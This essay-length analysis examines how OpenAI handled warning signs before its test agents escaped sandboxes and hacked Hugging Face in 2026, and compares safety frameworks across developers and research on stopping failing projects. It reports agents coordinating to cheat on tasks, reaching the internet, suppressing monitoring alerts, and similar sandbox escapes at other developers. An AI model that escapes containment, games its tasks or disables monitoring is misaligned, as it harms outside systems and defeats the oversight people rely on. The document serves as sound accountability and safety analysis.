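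Many of the agents on the message board had tasks that could not be solved in the intended way. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and these 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI could have reduced the pressure to cheat by removing these tasks or by giving agents credit for reporting that a task seemed impossible. It has since begun training models to report when a task seems impossible.

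METR's investigation is good evidence about the agents but poor evidence about the company, because it covered almost nothing before July 7 or after July 13. It therefore left out the decisions in May and June as well as the discovery. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), the agreement with OpenAI also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and of OpenAI's own investigation. An independent view would have been most useful on these subjects.

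OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the text, although METR says the text points out every removal that matters to the conclusions. METR took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. It had to hand much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. METR also admits to a conflict of interest, because a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators next time, and the researchers had this in mind when they decided on drafting and redactions. They stand by their conclusions. Investigators are rarely so open about such pressures, which readers should take seriously.

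California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16. He doesn't need to stay on good terms with the company, but he does have a case to win. In the Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped in the weeks before. Much of the dispute about May and June is over whether OpenAI ignored those signs or missed them.

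Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from risky practices. Bonta also pointed to OpenAI's disclosure in early October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn off monitoring. This matters for OpenAI's repairs after July because the company was relying heavily on monitoring to catch the next escape.

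OpenAI replied that it had investigated the incident openly and strengthened its safeguards, and that Bonta was singling it out for a problem every major AI developer had identified. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that Bonta accuses OpenAI of stonewalling state investigations. He described the Hugging Face attack as one of "80 known incidents," according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). Focal News, a small local outlet, adds the allegation in *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches at Government Agencies* (2026) that OpenAI had disclosed only 28 of them. If that is right, OpenAI had not disclosed about two thirds of the incidents, and the ones it chose to describe may not be typical.

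Company accounts are selective even when every statement in them is true. On August 26, OpenAI published a technical report and a blog post about the incident. In the report, it wrote that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response," which describes a possibility seen in hindsight. In the post, it wrote that they "should have," which admits a failure. Neither document explains why the team that saw the problem in May did not alert the people who handled the outage in July. Forlini notes that OpenAI also left out the instructions its researchers had given the agents.

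OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be true, but OpenAI had studied this incident closely and used what it learned to make its monitors better at recognizing this kind of behavior. The system may still miss the next incident.

### Anthropic, Meta and Google

Other developers had similar incidents, but less is documented about them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta both disclosed that their models had hacked real-world systems during pre-release testing. According to METR's account, reported by The Decoder, Anthropic's agents had escaped their sandboxes to cheat on tasks, much as OpenAI's had. METR had also documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.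 Google is the least visible of these companies in the record. Forkast counted four safety incidents at leading developers in three weeks of that summer, two involving OpenAI, one involving Anthropic's Claude and one involving Meta's Spark, but none at Google.

It is hard to tell from this which company is safest, because developers that search their records carefully will find more incidents, and those that publish them will look worse than those that keep quiet. As with Waymo's errors, a count is of little use unless outsiders know how many chances there were for something to go wrong and, for AI developers, how hard each company looked. The law does not always require developers to report incidents. The Next Web points out that European reporting duties apply once a developer has put a model on the market, and the main model in the Hugging Face attack was never for sale.

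In August, Anthropic publicly maintained that it did not need a pause like OpenAI's. Axios reported that the company believed its guardrails prevent the kind of misaligned behavior that might require one. Anthropic could be right, because its incidents may have been less serious or its repairs more thorough. But this is an optimistic commitment, made soon after Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into real systems. The claim would be easier to assess if the company described what it changed after those incidents and what future result would lead it to pause.

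When every developer reports similar incidents, each can also begin to treat its own as ordinary. OpenAI's reply to Bonta, that every major developer has the problem, is a fair objection to being singled out in court, but it would be a poor argument that the behavior is acceptable. AI developers could come to judge their incidents against one another's, much as NASA's reviewers judged new seal damage against old. An error found at every company probably comes from a shared training method rather than one careless team, so how common it is gives developers a reason to examine that method more closely.

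### Escalation, normalization or a failure to pass information on

OpenAI's account most directly supports the explanation that the main problem between May and July was a failure to pass on information, which left the people who could have acted knowing too little to do so. One team had seen the message board and the internet access in May, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know the board existed. This fits Vaughan's concept of structural secrecy.

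Three groups that each see only one warning can make defensible decisions that together produce a bad one. Suppose that the May team, the June responders and the July leaders each start with a 10 percent estimate that the sandboxes have a serious flaw, and that each group sees one warning as strong as those in the earlier example. Each would raise its estimate to 25 percent, which is below the limit of one third, and continue. Someone who had seen all three warnings would put the chance at 75 percent and stop. The real warnings came partly from the same activity, so they were not fully independent and the combined figure should be lower.

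Poor communication explains June 27 less well. The responders that day knew about the message board and could have advised a halt. They may not have known that agents had reached the internet a month earlier, but they could see the most important fact about the sandboxes, which was that the agents were not isolated. OpenAI also has an obvious reason to favor this explanation, since it is the one that reflects best on the company, attributing the failure to communication channels rather than to anyone's judgment.

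Normalization fits the June decision better. Developers have long known that models find unintended ways to score well on tests, which they call reward hacking. OpenAI describes it as common to all of today's leading models and usually patches each case as it appears. People who see such behavior all the time may treat a new and more dangerous form of it as routine. The quick return to testing on July 7 also fits normalization, since it followed the usual practice of finding the flaw and patching it.

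There is no evidence that OpenAI's tolerance of anomalous behaviour grew. Vaughan could compare years of NASA's formal reviews, whereas OpenAI's record contains three decisions in about six weeks, apparently made by different people, and the response to the July outage was stricter than the response in June. OpenAI may also have had no clear standard to drift from. It expected its agents to stay isolated, but it started to define which kinds of misbehaviour staff must report upward, and how they should respond, only after the attack. The June responders may simply have misjudged something new.

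Escalation of commitment is the explanation with the weakest support. It would require someone at OpenAI to have understood that the testing plan was failing and continued anyway, perhaps to protect a schedule or an earlier decision. The company kept testing dangerous abilities with reduced safeguards after three warning signals, and it had reasons to hurry because it was preparing Astra and competing with other developers. But the main model in the attack was not intended for release, so no launch date is known to have depended on it, and no published document shows that anyone argued for a halt and was overruled.

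After July 20, OpenAI also shut down a family of models it had spent money to build, paused training twice and canceled a release. These decisions suggest that the company was willing to stop, but they are limited evidence because Hugging Face and the public knew about the attack by then. In the 1989 reputation model, managers lose their reason to continue once everyone has seen the bad news. OpenAI's later pauses therefore reveal little about what it would have done in June with bad news known only to its own staff.

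The people involved may also have weighed ambiguous evidence reasonably and been unlucky, as Bowen would suggest. In a test that requires agents to hack software, it is hard to tell a dangerous attack from a successful one. But OpenAI could easily have reduced that ambiguity by stopping the run for a few days and reading the agents' messages to one another, many of which explicitly asked for help with cheating or gaining access.

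Messages among OpenAI's staff from late May, June 27 and the days before testing resumed would help decide between these explanations. If the responders wrote that agents do this all the time, that would point to normalization. If someone wrote that a halt would delay Astra, the case for escalation would be much stronger. California may be able to obtain such messages through its lawsuit, but METR's investigators could not obtain them under their agreement.

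## How AI developers' written safety commitments changed

The safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, are public, although OpenAI's staff messages from May and June 2026 may never be. The earliest versions of the frameworks date from 2023, before the incidents of 2026. Readers can see what each developer promised before the promise became difficult to keep, and what happened shortly before each change.

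### OpenAI's clause about its rivals

OpenAI published its first *Preparedness Framework* in December 2023 and a second version in April 2025. The 2025 version covers three AI abilities that could help to kill or gravely injure thousands of people or do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage: making biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research. Each ability has two thresholds, High and Critical. Before OpenAI releases a model that reaches High, it must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development, and until OpenAI has specified which safeguards would be sufficient, it must "halt further development."

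Another clause lets OpenAI change its own requirements if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must rigorously confirm the rival's release, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

The reasoning is partly sound, because a safeguard achieves less when attackers can get the same help elsewhere. But staying ahead of a careless rival requires little. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 99 percent of attempts at misuse and the rival's stopped 90 percent, OpenAI could drop to 91 percent and still be ahead, even though nine times as many attempts would succeed. Only OpenAI's own judgment about the overall risk would prevent this. If several developers adopted such a clause, each could measure itself against the weakest, and the industry's standard could fall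 in small steps, as NASA's did. OpenAI does not appear to have used the clause so far.

The 2025 version also strengthened some commitments and weakened others. OpenAI added a requirement for safeguards against misaligned models in some large-scale internal uses. It also removed persuasion from the framework and left it to its usage policies, a change that *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported in its headline. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the new version "clearly better" but not much of a commitment, because OpenAI said almost nothing about how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked.

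### What the framework obliges OpenAI to do

Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, classified each of the framework's provisions as demanding, requesting, encouraging or merely allowing an action. They found requests for some safety measures but no demands. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, appoints the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the evidence. The chief executive or designee also decides what resources the safety work gets, and can accept or reject the group's advice or act without it. The board can reverse those decisions but does not have to.

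Coggins and colleagues stress that the framework is only a PDF file, but so are most company policies, including ones that staff follow strictly. They also report that the chief executive helps to lead the board's safety committee, but their evidence is an announcement from 2024. Their finding about who decides is stronger because it comes from OpenAI's own wording. OpenAI wrote stopping rules in advance but left the authority to stop with the executive who also makes the final decision on releases.

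Even so, a weak obligation can change what a company does. OpenAI gave the Critical threshold as its reason for restricting work on Astra in August 2026. But in 2025 it had listed detailed security controls only for High models and left the Critical standard for later, so it had decided when to stop without deciding what would allow it to continue. It worked out the stricter requirements after the August finding, while work on a valuable new model was restricted.

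A more serious gap is that the framework's thresholds don't require OpenAI to halt when a model misbehaves. They measure only what a model can do. OpenAI did promise to check the information and review its safeguards if it found "reasonable evidence" that they were not working as expected. That provision comes closest to covering the warning signals of May and June 2026, but OpenAI could have honored it without stopping anything. OpenAI had already identified the danger in 2025, when it wrote that models able to get past sandboxes or monitoring could compromise its ability to track every other risk.

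### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The company promised to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up (quoted in PC Gamer). GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the promise covered both development and release, and applied if Anthropic could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level.

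Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped this promise. It instead contains recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap of safety goals, risk reports with provisions for outside review, and an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Firstpost reports that Anthropic attributed the decision to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) reports that the company also argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, which could leave the world "less safe."

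Unlike the two companies in the earlier example, which each keep going to avoid losing customers, Anthropic claims that stopping alone could harm everyone. Suppose a careful developer has a 2 percent chance of causing a disaster and a careless rival has a 10 percent chance. If both continue, the chance of at least one disaster is 11.8 percent (1 − 0.98 × 0.90). If the careful developer pauses, the rival may face less pressure to be safe. The pause makes things worse if the rival's risk then rises to 13 percent, but helps if it rises only to 11 percent.

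Anthropic could be right, but the argument depends on Anthropic's own risk and on how much a pause would change a rival's behavior, which is very hard to measure. If warning incidents raised the careful developer's risk from 2 to 5 percent, continuing would mean a 14.5 percent chance of disaster overall, and pausing would be safer even if the rival's risk rose to 13 percent. The old promise would have settled the question in advance. Now Anthropic has to estimate its own risk after each incident, under the same competition that it gives as a reason for not pausing.

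The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the subject closely think Anthropic broke its commitments. Whether or not that is fair, a promise that a company withdraws when competition increases gives outsiders little protection, because that is when they need it most. In Anthropic's favor, it changed the text openly and gave its reasons, which made the change easier to detect than if it had kept the promise on paper and quietly ignored it.

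Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which appears to be the latest, lists four revisions after February in its change log, the last on July 8, 2026. The April 29 revision gave more power to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that appoints some of Anthropic's directors. According to Anthropic, the trust can now request outside reviews of the risk reports and must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers.

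Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and revised it at least twice in 2025. In the February version, the company wrote that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. In September it added a threshold for harmful manipulation and covered models that might interfere with people's ability to direct or shut them down. It added the manipulation threshold five months after OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its own framework, although both companies faced much the same competition.

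### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would rewrite its framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the decision to the breach and to the finding about Astra. OpenAI named both events in its announcement but told reporters that the new measures were part of a broader tightening and not simply a reaction to the breach (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026).

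OpenAI changed some of its rules before it had revised its written framework. Its monitoring system now alerts the safety, security and research teams when it flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary. If they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This partly fills the gap in the 2025 framework, because a model's behavior can now trigger a pause even when the teams are unsure whether the alert is correct. Under such a rule, the responders who traced the June 27 alert to an improvised message board would have found it hard to let the evaluation continue.

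OpenAI also now requires monitoring whenever it trains or evaluates models above a certain level of ability with tools. Previously, it chose which models to monitor by how dangerous they seemed, an optimistic commitment that worked only if its predictions were right. It left the model that escaped unmonitored because it had underestimated what the model could do, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, whom Constantin quotes.

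OpenAI's framework has changed more slowly. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the text before any of its models reached the Critical level. When it announced on September 1, 2026, that Astra had reached that level, it still linked to the April 2025 version. On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document their safety arguments before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. OpenAI was still "working on a framework" to turn such practices into rules. It called full safety cases (structured, evidence-backed arguments that an activity is acceptably safe) an "aspirational north star" that it was still working toward. In November OpenAI described how it manages risk from training to release, but the April 2025 text appears to remain the latest published version of the framework.

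OpenAI had written only that it "expected" to update the text, so it did not break a promise by missing its own deadline. But the delay shows why Coggins and colleagues' distinction between requests and demands matters.

Safety commitments need staff to apply them, and a comparison of published texts would not show whether a developer had disbanded that staff. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, the month of the attack, but OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

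### Whether AI developers are normalizing deviance

Barkett and colleagues argue that AI developers show four mechanisms that preceded earlier disasters.

- Production pressure comes from commercial competition and from the rivalry between the United States and China. People who urge caution have to prove their case against those who want to move fast.
- False assurance from prior success arises when a model passes its tests and causes no obvious trouble after release. Developers take this as evidence that both the model and the tests are sound, so it becomes harder to argue for stricter standards for the next, more capable model.
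- Structural secrecy arises because safety staff, product teams and executives work with different information, and people who find a flaw may have no power to change a release.
- Erosion of independent oversight is, in their view, perhaps the most advanced of the four. Developers write, apply and enforce their own safety policies. Barkett and colleagues compare this to the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner that crashed twice in 2018 and 2019, after Boeing employees had done much of the certification work on behalf of the American aviation regulator.

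The evidence for the four is uneven. The frameworks support the claim about oversight, since OpenAI's chief executive makes the final decision under OpenAI's own rules. "Erosion" may be the wrong word, though, because no regulator ever certified AI models the way regulators certify aircraft. Outside scrutiny also increased in 2026. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot in which four outside groups, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, examine the company's models and safeguards from inside. For production pressure, Barkett and colleagues cite mostly theoretical and policy writing about AI races. Such work can explain why a developer would feel pressure, but it can't show whether the pressure changed a particular decision.

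Barkett and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They chose their three disasters because investigators had documented them unusually well, so the cases show how the mechanisms work but not how often they end in failure. NASA's engineers could measure the damage to an O-ring, whereas AI researchers may disagree about whether a model's behavior is abnormal. AI developers also know much more about these risks than NASA or Boeing did at a comparable stage. Most importantly, they concede that the departures of safety researchers and the revisions of safety policies are consistent both with normalization and with companies learning under difficult conditions.

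Lemieux and Abouzeid are more cautious and conclude that normalization "remains a hypothesis." They have only one episode per organization, which cannot show that people repeatedly accepted a deviation. They also lack a history of decisions long enough to test the idea. They do find other organizational failures. OpenAI's agents left their first message for one another on May 12, about seven weeks before the outage on July 4. OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute all tested models' hacking abilities without the safeguards that protect commercial products, though the institute did so deliberately.

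The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because Barkett and colleagues argue mainly that the conditions for normalization exist, while Lemieux and Abouzeid ask whether the process has been observed. A company can have all four mechanisms and still respond properly to each warning. Lemieux and Abouzeid have the better case on the second, stricter question, since nobody has documented an AI developer accepting one deviation and later a larger one.

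The developers say they are adapting to evidence. OpenAI said in August that its standards had to stay ahead of its models' growing abilities, and its stricter monitoring rules are consistent with this. Lemieux and Abouzeid describe a change of mind at Anthropic that supports the claim better, because it went against the company's interest. In July 2026 Anthropic attributed its models' break-ins mostly to faults in the test setup, partly because the models had stated in their reasoning that they were in a simulation. In September, after further experiments, it concluded that this reasoning had been biased toward that convenient answer, which moved some of the blame from the setup to the models. This is good evidence that Anthropic learned something about the incidents, but it doesn't show that the company's written commitments changed as a result.

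### Testing learning against normalization

Barkett and colleagues' test is whether developers revise their frameworks in response to safety information or to competitors' moves. They also predict how the frameworks will change in each case. They expect a developer that is learning to qualify or strengthen its capability thresholds, and one that is normalizing deviance to make its procedures more permissive and entrench clauses that let it adjust to rivals. Frameworks suit this test because they cover several years, whereas the incident records cover a few months.

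| Revision | Preceding incident | Preceding competitive event | Direction of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | None known | More developers building advanced models | Mixed |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | None known | Frequent releases by rivals, none clearly linked | Stricter |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | None known | "Heightened competition" | Looser on pausing, stricter on reporting |
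| Anthropic, April 29, 2026 | None known | None clearly linked | Stricter on outside review |
| OpenAI, May 2026 (separate legal framework) | Agents reached the internet two days earlier | None clearly linked | Unclear |
| OpenAI, August 2026 (announced) | Hugging Face attack | Rivals approaching the same abilities | Stricter so far |

Anthropic's February revision fits normalization best and OpenAI's August announcement fits learning best, though neither is a clean case. Anthropic gave competition as its reason, and a company can yield to competition without coming to see a danger as acceptable. NASA's engineers believed that flying was safe, whereas Anthropic argued that pausing unilaterally could be more dangerous. The test can therefore misclassify a response to rivals as normalization. Loosening a rule because nothing had gone wrong under it so far would be a clearer sign of normalization,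 but Anthropic did not give that reason.

OpenAI's August announcement followed an incident, but outside pressure could also explain both the stricter rules and the later pauses. Until the new framework is published, nobody can tell whether OpenAI will keep the clause about rivals.

The April 2025 revision is ambiguous in another way. OpenAI's reasons for it included more frequent releases and a growing number of competitors, and The Decoder notes that it came shortly after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews. The clause about rivals also matches what Barkett and colleagues predict under normalization. But OpenAI wrote in the same document that its models had been safe to release mainly because of their own limitations, and that it would soon need safeguards it could rely on. OpenAI thus declined to treat its clean record as proof that its methods worked, which is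 the opposite of false assurance.

On May 28, 2026, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026). According to Lemieux and Abouzeid, OpenAI's agents had first reached the internet on May 26, so a researcher who looked only at dates might record the framework as learning from an incident. Its purpose is clearly legal, however, so the test should count it as neither learning nor normalization. As more such laws take effect, developers will revise more of their policies for reasons unrelated to either.

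Competitive events also happen so often that almost any revision will come soon after one. If rivals release an important model once a month on average, at random times, any given date has an 86 percent chance of falling within 60 days after a release. A researcher would need to show that revisions follow releases more often than this, or find documents that connect the two.

Six revisions are too few to distinguish learning from normalization. If each were equally likely to look like either one by chance, at least five of the six would still point the same way about 22 percent of the time. These revisions also provide less information than six independent ones would, because three come from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, and a developer's earlier choices affect its later ones. Researchers would do better to divide each revision into separate changes and have people who don't know the dates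 judge whether each change is stricter or looser. That would at least prevent a researcher who already believes in normalization from reading a mixed document as a loosening. The changes still wouldn't be independent, and the judgments wouldn't show why a company made them.

OpenAI's next framework should be more informative than any row in the table, because the company will have to decide which of its emergency measures to make permanent. If it writes the 30-minute rule into the text and sets conditions for resuming work after a Critical finding, its response to one incident will become a commitment that outsiders can hold it to. OpenAI could drop the rule without publishing a revision if it kept the rule only as an internal practice.

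## What helps an organization change course

Nobody has tested whether a rule like OpenAI's 30-minute pause works at an AI company. The closest evidence comes from experiments with students and managers, studies of bank lending, and the history of an airport that opened 16 months late. Most remedies either set a stopping standard in advance or give the decision to someone new.

### Targets and stopping rules

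Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation strategies*, tested several remedies on people deciding what to do about a losing project. The three most effective were setting a minimum target and changing the policy if results fell short of it, making failure less threatening, and judging people by how they made the decision rather than by how the project turned out. Telling people to write out the advantages and disadvantages of each option was not among the most effective.

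Setting a minimum target should help because it defines failure before anyone has a result to defend. Judging managers by how they make decisions should also help, since a manager whose career depends on the outcome has a reason to gamble on a late recovery.

The finding about process has not held up. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies* lists one replication, by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues in 2021, and records it as failed. They kept as close to the original materials as they could but did not reproduce the effects, so they ran a second experiment that pressed participants harder to account for their decisions. A company may still want to judge its managers by process, since luck affects results, but it shouldn't rely on this to prevent escalation. The replication dealt with accountability, so it doesn't affect the finding about minimum targets.

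Stopping rules seem to work better when someone other than the decision-maker sets them. In *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997) describe experiments in which senior executives showed a strong bias toward continuing with failing product launches. The researchers tested five decision aids. Better information did little to reduce the bias, and neither did asking executives to choose their own stopping rule at launch. Bringing in a new decision-maker or using a stopping rule set by someone else was more effective.

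A rule that executives set for themselves could fail because it is too lenient. Suppose a good product sells an average of 12,000 units in its first year and a bad one 8,000, each with a standard deviation of 2,000. Stopping every product that sells fewer than 10,000 units would end about 84 percent of the bad products and 16 percent of the good ones. An executive who is hopeful at launch might set the minimum at 8,000 instead, which would keep nearly all the good products but stop only half of the bad ones.

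The executive could also choose a sensible target and then make an exception. A team that sells 9,800 units against a target of 10,000 may feel that it has nearly succeeded, much like the managers who thought they had come too far to quit. Someone else should set the target if the problem is that the executive makes it too lenient, or apply it if the problem is exceptions.

AI developers' safety frameworks are mostly rules the developers set for themselves, so these experiments give reason to doubt them. OpenAI did follow its own Critical threshold when it restricted work on Astra, which counts against the most pessimistic reading. But that threshold was published, so outsiders could have noticed an exception, and the executives in the experiments had less reason to worry about being noticed.

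### Replacing the manager

Barton, Duchon and Dunegan (1989), in *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, tested the effect of bringing in a new decision-maker. The participants were 123 employees with managerial experience at an international engineering firm, whose management helped write the scenario. Each played a general manager whose division had set aside $100,000 to win a $1 million sale. The division had spent $60,000, and the customer now seemed likely to choose a competitor. Participants could stop, or risk the remaining $40,000 on a 20 percent chance of recovering the whole $100,000.

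Half of the participants read that they had approved the spending themselves, and half that a predecessor had. Barton and colleagues also varied the feedback. Some participants read that the original manager had shown good judgment, and others that the manager had shown poor judgment and that the result could be viewed as a disaster.

| Decision-maker | Feedback on the first decision | Chose to continue | Lowest chance of success they would accept, on average |
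|---|---|---|---|
| Original manager | Good judgment | 21 of 31 (68%) | 29% |
| Original manager | Poor judgment | 9 of 29 (31%) | 49% |
| Successor | Good judgment | 11 of 28 (39%) | 41% |
| Successor | Poor judgment | 15 of 30 (50%) | 40% |

Overall, 50 percent of the original managers and 45 percent of the successors continued. Replacing the manager helped after praise, but after criticism the original managers were the most willing to stop. Barton and colleagues therefore suggest keeping the original manager and presenting disappointing results in a negative light.

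The scenario's figures cast doubt on that advice. Spending $40,000 for a chance of recovering $100,000 is worthwhile only if the chance is above 40 percent. The successors' averages of 40 and 41 percent were almost exactly right. Managers who had received praise would have continued with much worse odds, and those who had received criticism would have given up some projects worth finishing. Criticism made people stop, which was correct in this case, but did not improve their judgment of when to stop. Individual answers varied widely, however, and 26 of the 58 successors who made a choice still took the bad gamble.

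The experiment has other limits. Participants only imagined having made the first decision. Those who read praise saw the choice described as saving $40,000, while those who read criticism saw it described as accepting a $60,000 loss, so the effect of the feedback can't be separated from that of the wording. Participants also all received accurate figures, whereas managers in a company who expect blame have a reason to soften their reports. The auditors in Keil and colleagues' survey often saw softened reports in escalated projects.

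Barton and colleagues' result seems to contradict Simonson and Staw's finding that making failure less threatening helps. The two may be compatible, because telling managers their judgment was good also endorses the investment. A board could instead tell a manager that stopping the project will not count against them, without saying the project was a good idea.

New decision-makers and outside oversight take substantial resources and have adverse effects, according to *Promoting De-Escalation of Commitment*, which reports psychological experiments on an alternative to them. A small team may have only one person who understands the technology well enough to make decisions about it. If that person started the project, a successor may have to rely on their account of it.

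### The bank whose officers avoided its trigger

The best evidence from a working organization comes from *Banking on commitment* (McNamara, Moon and Bromiley, 2002), which examined a bank's commercial lending decisions. Under the bank's rules, when a borrower's risk rating became bad enough, the bank monitored the loan officer more closely or gave the loan to a different officer. Both measures reduced escalation.

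But some officers resisted downgrading a borrower when a worse rating would trigger the bank's intervention. McNamara and colleagues call this intervention avoidance. These officers also escalated their commitment to the borrowers whose ratings they had protected. Because the ratings stayed the same, the bank's rules did not apply to the kind of loan they were written for.

The harm from officers shielding borrowers from intervention depends on how often they do it. Suppose 100 borrowers deteriorate enough to need intervention, and each intervention saves the bank $1 million. Suppose also that when an officer avoids intervention, the officer lends the borrower more and the bank loses an extra $2 million. If officers shield 20 borrowers, the bank saves $80 million on the other 80 and loses $40 million on those 20, so the intervention rule is still worth having. If they shield more than a third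 of the borrowers, the rule does more harm than good.

The bank's reports would probably not show the problem, because intervention would appear to work well on the loans it reached and the shielded loans would appear not to need it. To find the shielded loans, the bank could look for an unusual number of borrowers rated one step short of the trigger, and check how many borrowers defaulted without ever having received a bad rating.

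A trigger can therefore distort the measurement it depends on, especially when the person making the measurement stands to lose from the response. An officer who downgrades a borrower may lose the loan, face more questions and look like a poor judge of customers. Officers knew their borrowers and may sometimes have had good reasons to wait, but a rating that also triggers supervision no longer reflects risk alone.

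An organization can require a second review based on facts the decision-maker can't easily change. Berg (2014) studied 75,000 mortgage applications at a large European bank from 2008 to 2011. Any loan that "hard information" marked as risky needed a risk manager's approval. Because the threshold was sharp and moved during the period, Berg could compare similar applications with and without this second approval, and he found that involving risk managers reduced defaults. The bank rewarded loan officers for volume and risk managers for limiting risk, so each side had a reason to challenge the other.

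This decision was about new loans, so nobody yet had a failing investment to defend, and mortgages produce plenty of data to base a rule on. AI developers have much less data. They often have to judge from ambiguous records whether an agent has misbehaved, so their position is closer to that of the commercial loan officers.

### How Denver changed its baggage system

Denver planned to open its new airport in October 1993 with an automated baggage system, in which computers would direct thousands of small carts along miles of track. The system cost about $193 million. The airport did not open until February 1995.

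*De-escalating Information Technology Projects* (Montealegre and Keil, 2000) divides Denver's retreat from its automated airport baggage system into four stages: recognizing the problem, re-examining the plan, searching for an alternative and carrying out an exit. The problem became hard to deny in the spring of 1994, when reporters invited by the city to a test watched the machinery jam and damage bags. Mayor Wellington Webb then postponed the airport's opening without setting a new date, and the city hired Logplan, a German consulting firm, to review the system. In August, Webb announced that Denver would build a conventional system, with tugs pulling luggage carts, for about $50 million.

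Outsiders put the city under heavy pressure. Airlines were waiting to move in, rating agencies had downgraded the airport's debt, and the delay was costing about $1 million a day. At that rate, the conventional system would pay for itself if it brought the opening forward by 50 days. The city could now compare the cost of a substitute with the cost of waiting, instead of having to choose between the automated system and an admission of failure.

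Webb presented the conventional system as a backup, so the city could open the airport without declaring the automated one a mistake. When the airport opened, the automated system served only United Airlines' concourse. *Cutting Your Losses*, an article on getting organizations out of failing projects, would count this redirection as de-escalation.

Saving face meant keeping part of the automated system, which United used until 2005, and scrapping the whole system might have been cheaper. One case is also not enough to establish which of these pressures was necessary. Denver was an unusually public project, and anyone could calculate the cost of delay, whereas few people outside an AI developer would know that it had postponed a training run or what the delay cost.

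The substitute may be the most useful part of the case, and the old version of GPT-4o served the same purpose for OpenAI. A developer that keeps an older model running, or prepares a less ambitious experiment in advance, gives its staff an alternative to continuing or stopping entirely.

### The new rules at AI companies

Besides the 30-minute rule, OpenAI now has a central system that can halt any research job, which it announced in *Control Room* on November 9, 2026. It has also introduced reviews before a model moves to wider use, guidelines for safety cases, and deadlines for disclosing incidents.

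According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026.

These rules are too new for anyone to have measured their effects. The table compares them with the evidence on similar remedies.

| Rule | Cause it addresses | Support from similar remedies | How people could game it | Who may restart work |
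|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause if staff can't clear a severe alert in 30 minutes | Doubt counts in favor of continuing | Moderate: fixed stopping rules helped executives | Rate alerts as less severe, or clear them too easily | OpenAI, which named no one in its August announcement |
| Central halt | A decision to stop takes effect slowly or not at all | Little, since the experiments began after the decision | Run jobs outside the system | OpenAI |
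| Review before wider use | A project's founders judge their own work | Moderate: a second approval reduced mortgage defaults | Keep a model in research, or call it a minor update | OpenAI's chief executive or a designee, under the 2025 framework |
| Safety-case guidelines | Nobody writes down or checks the assumptions | Weak: the benefit of process accountability failed to replicate | Decide first and write the argument afterward | OpenAI |
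| Disclosure deadlines | Only insiders know the bad news | Moderate: unequal information increased escalation in experiments | Classify an incident as needing a long investigation | Does not apply, as disclosure stops no work |
| Outside auditors | A company assesses its own controls | Indirect: closer monitoring reduced escalation at a bank | Choose a lenient auditor, or limit what it examines | The company, on the terms announced so far |

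### Pausing on an alert

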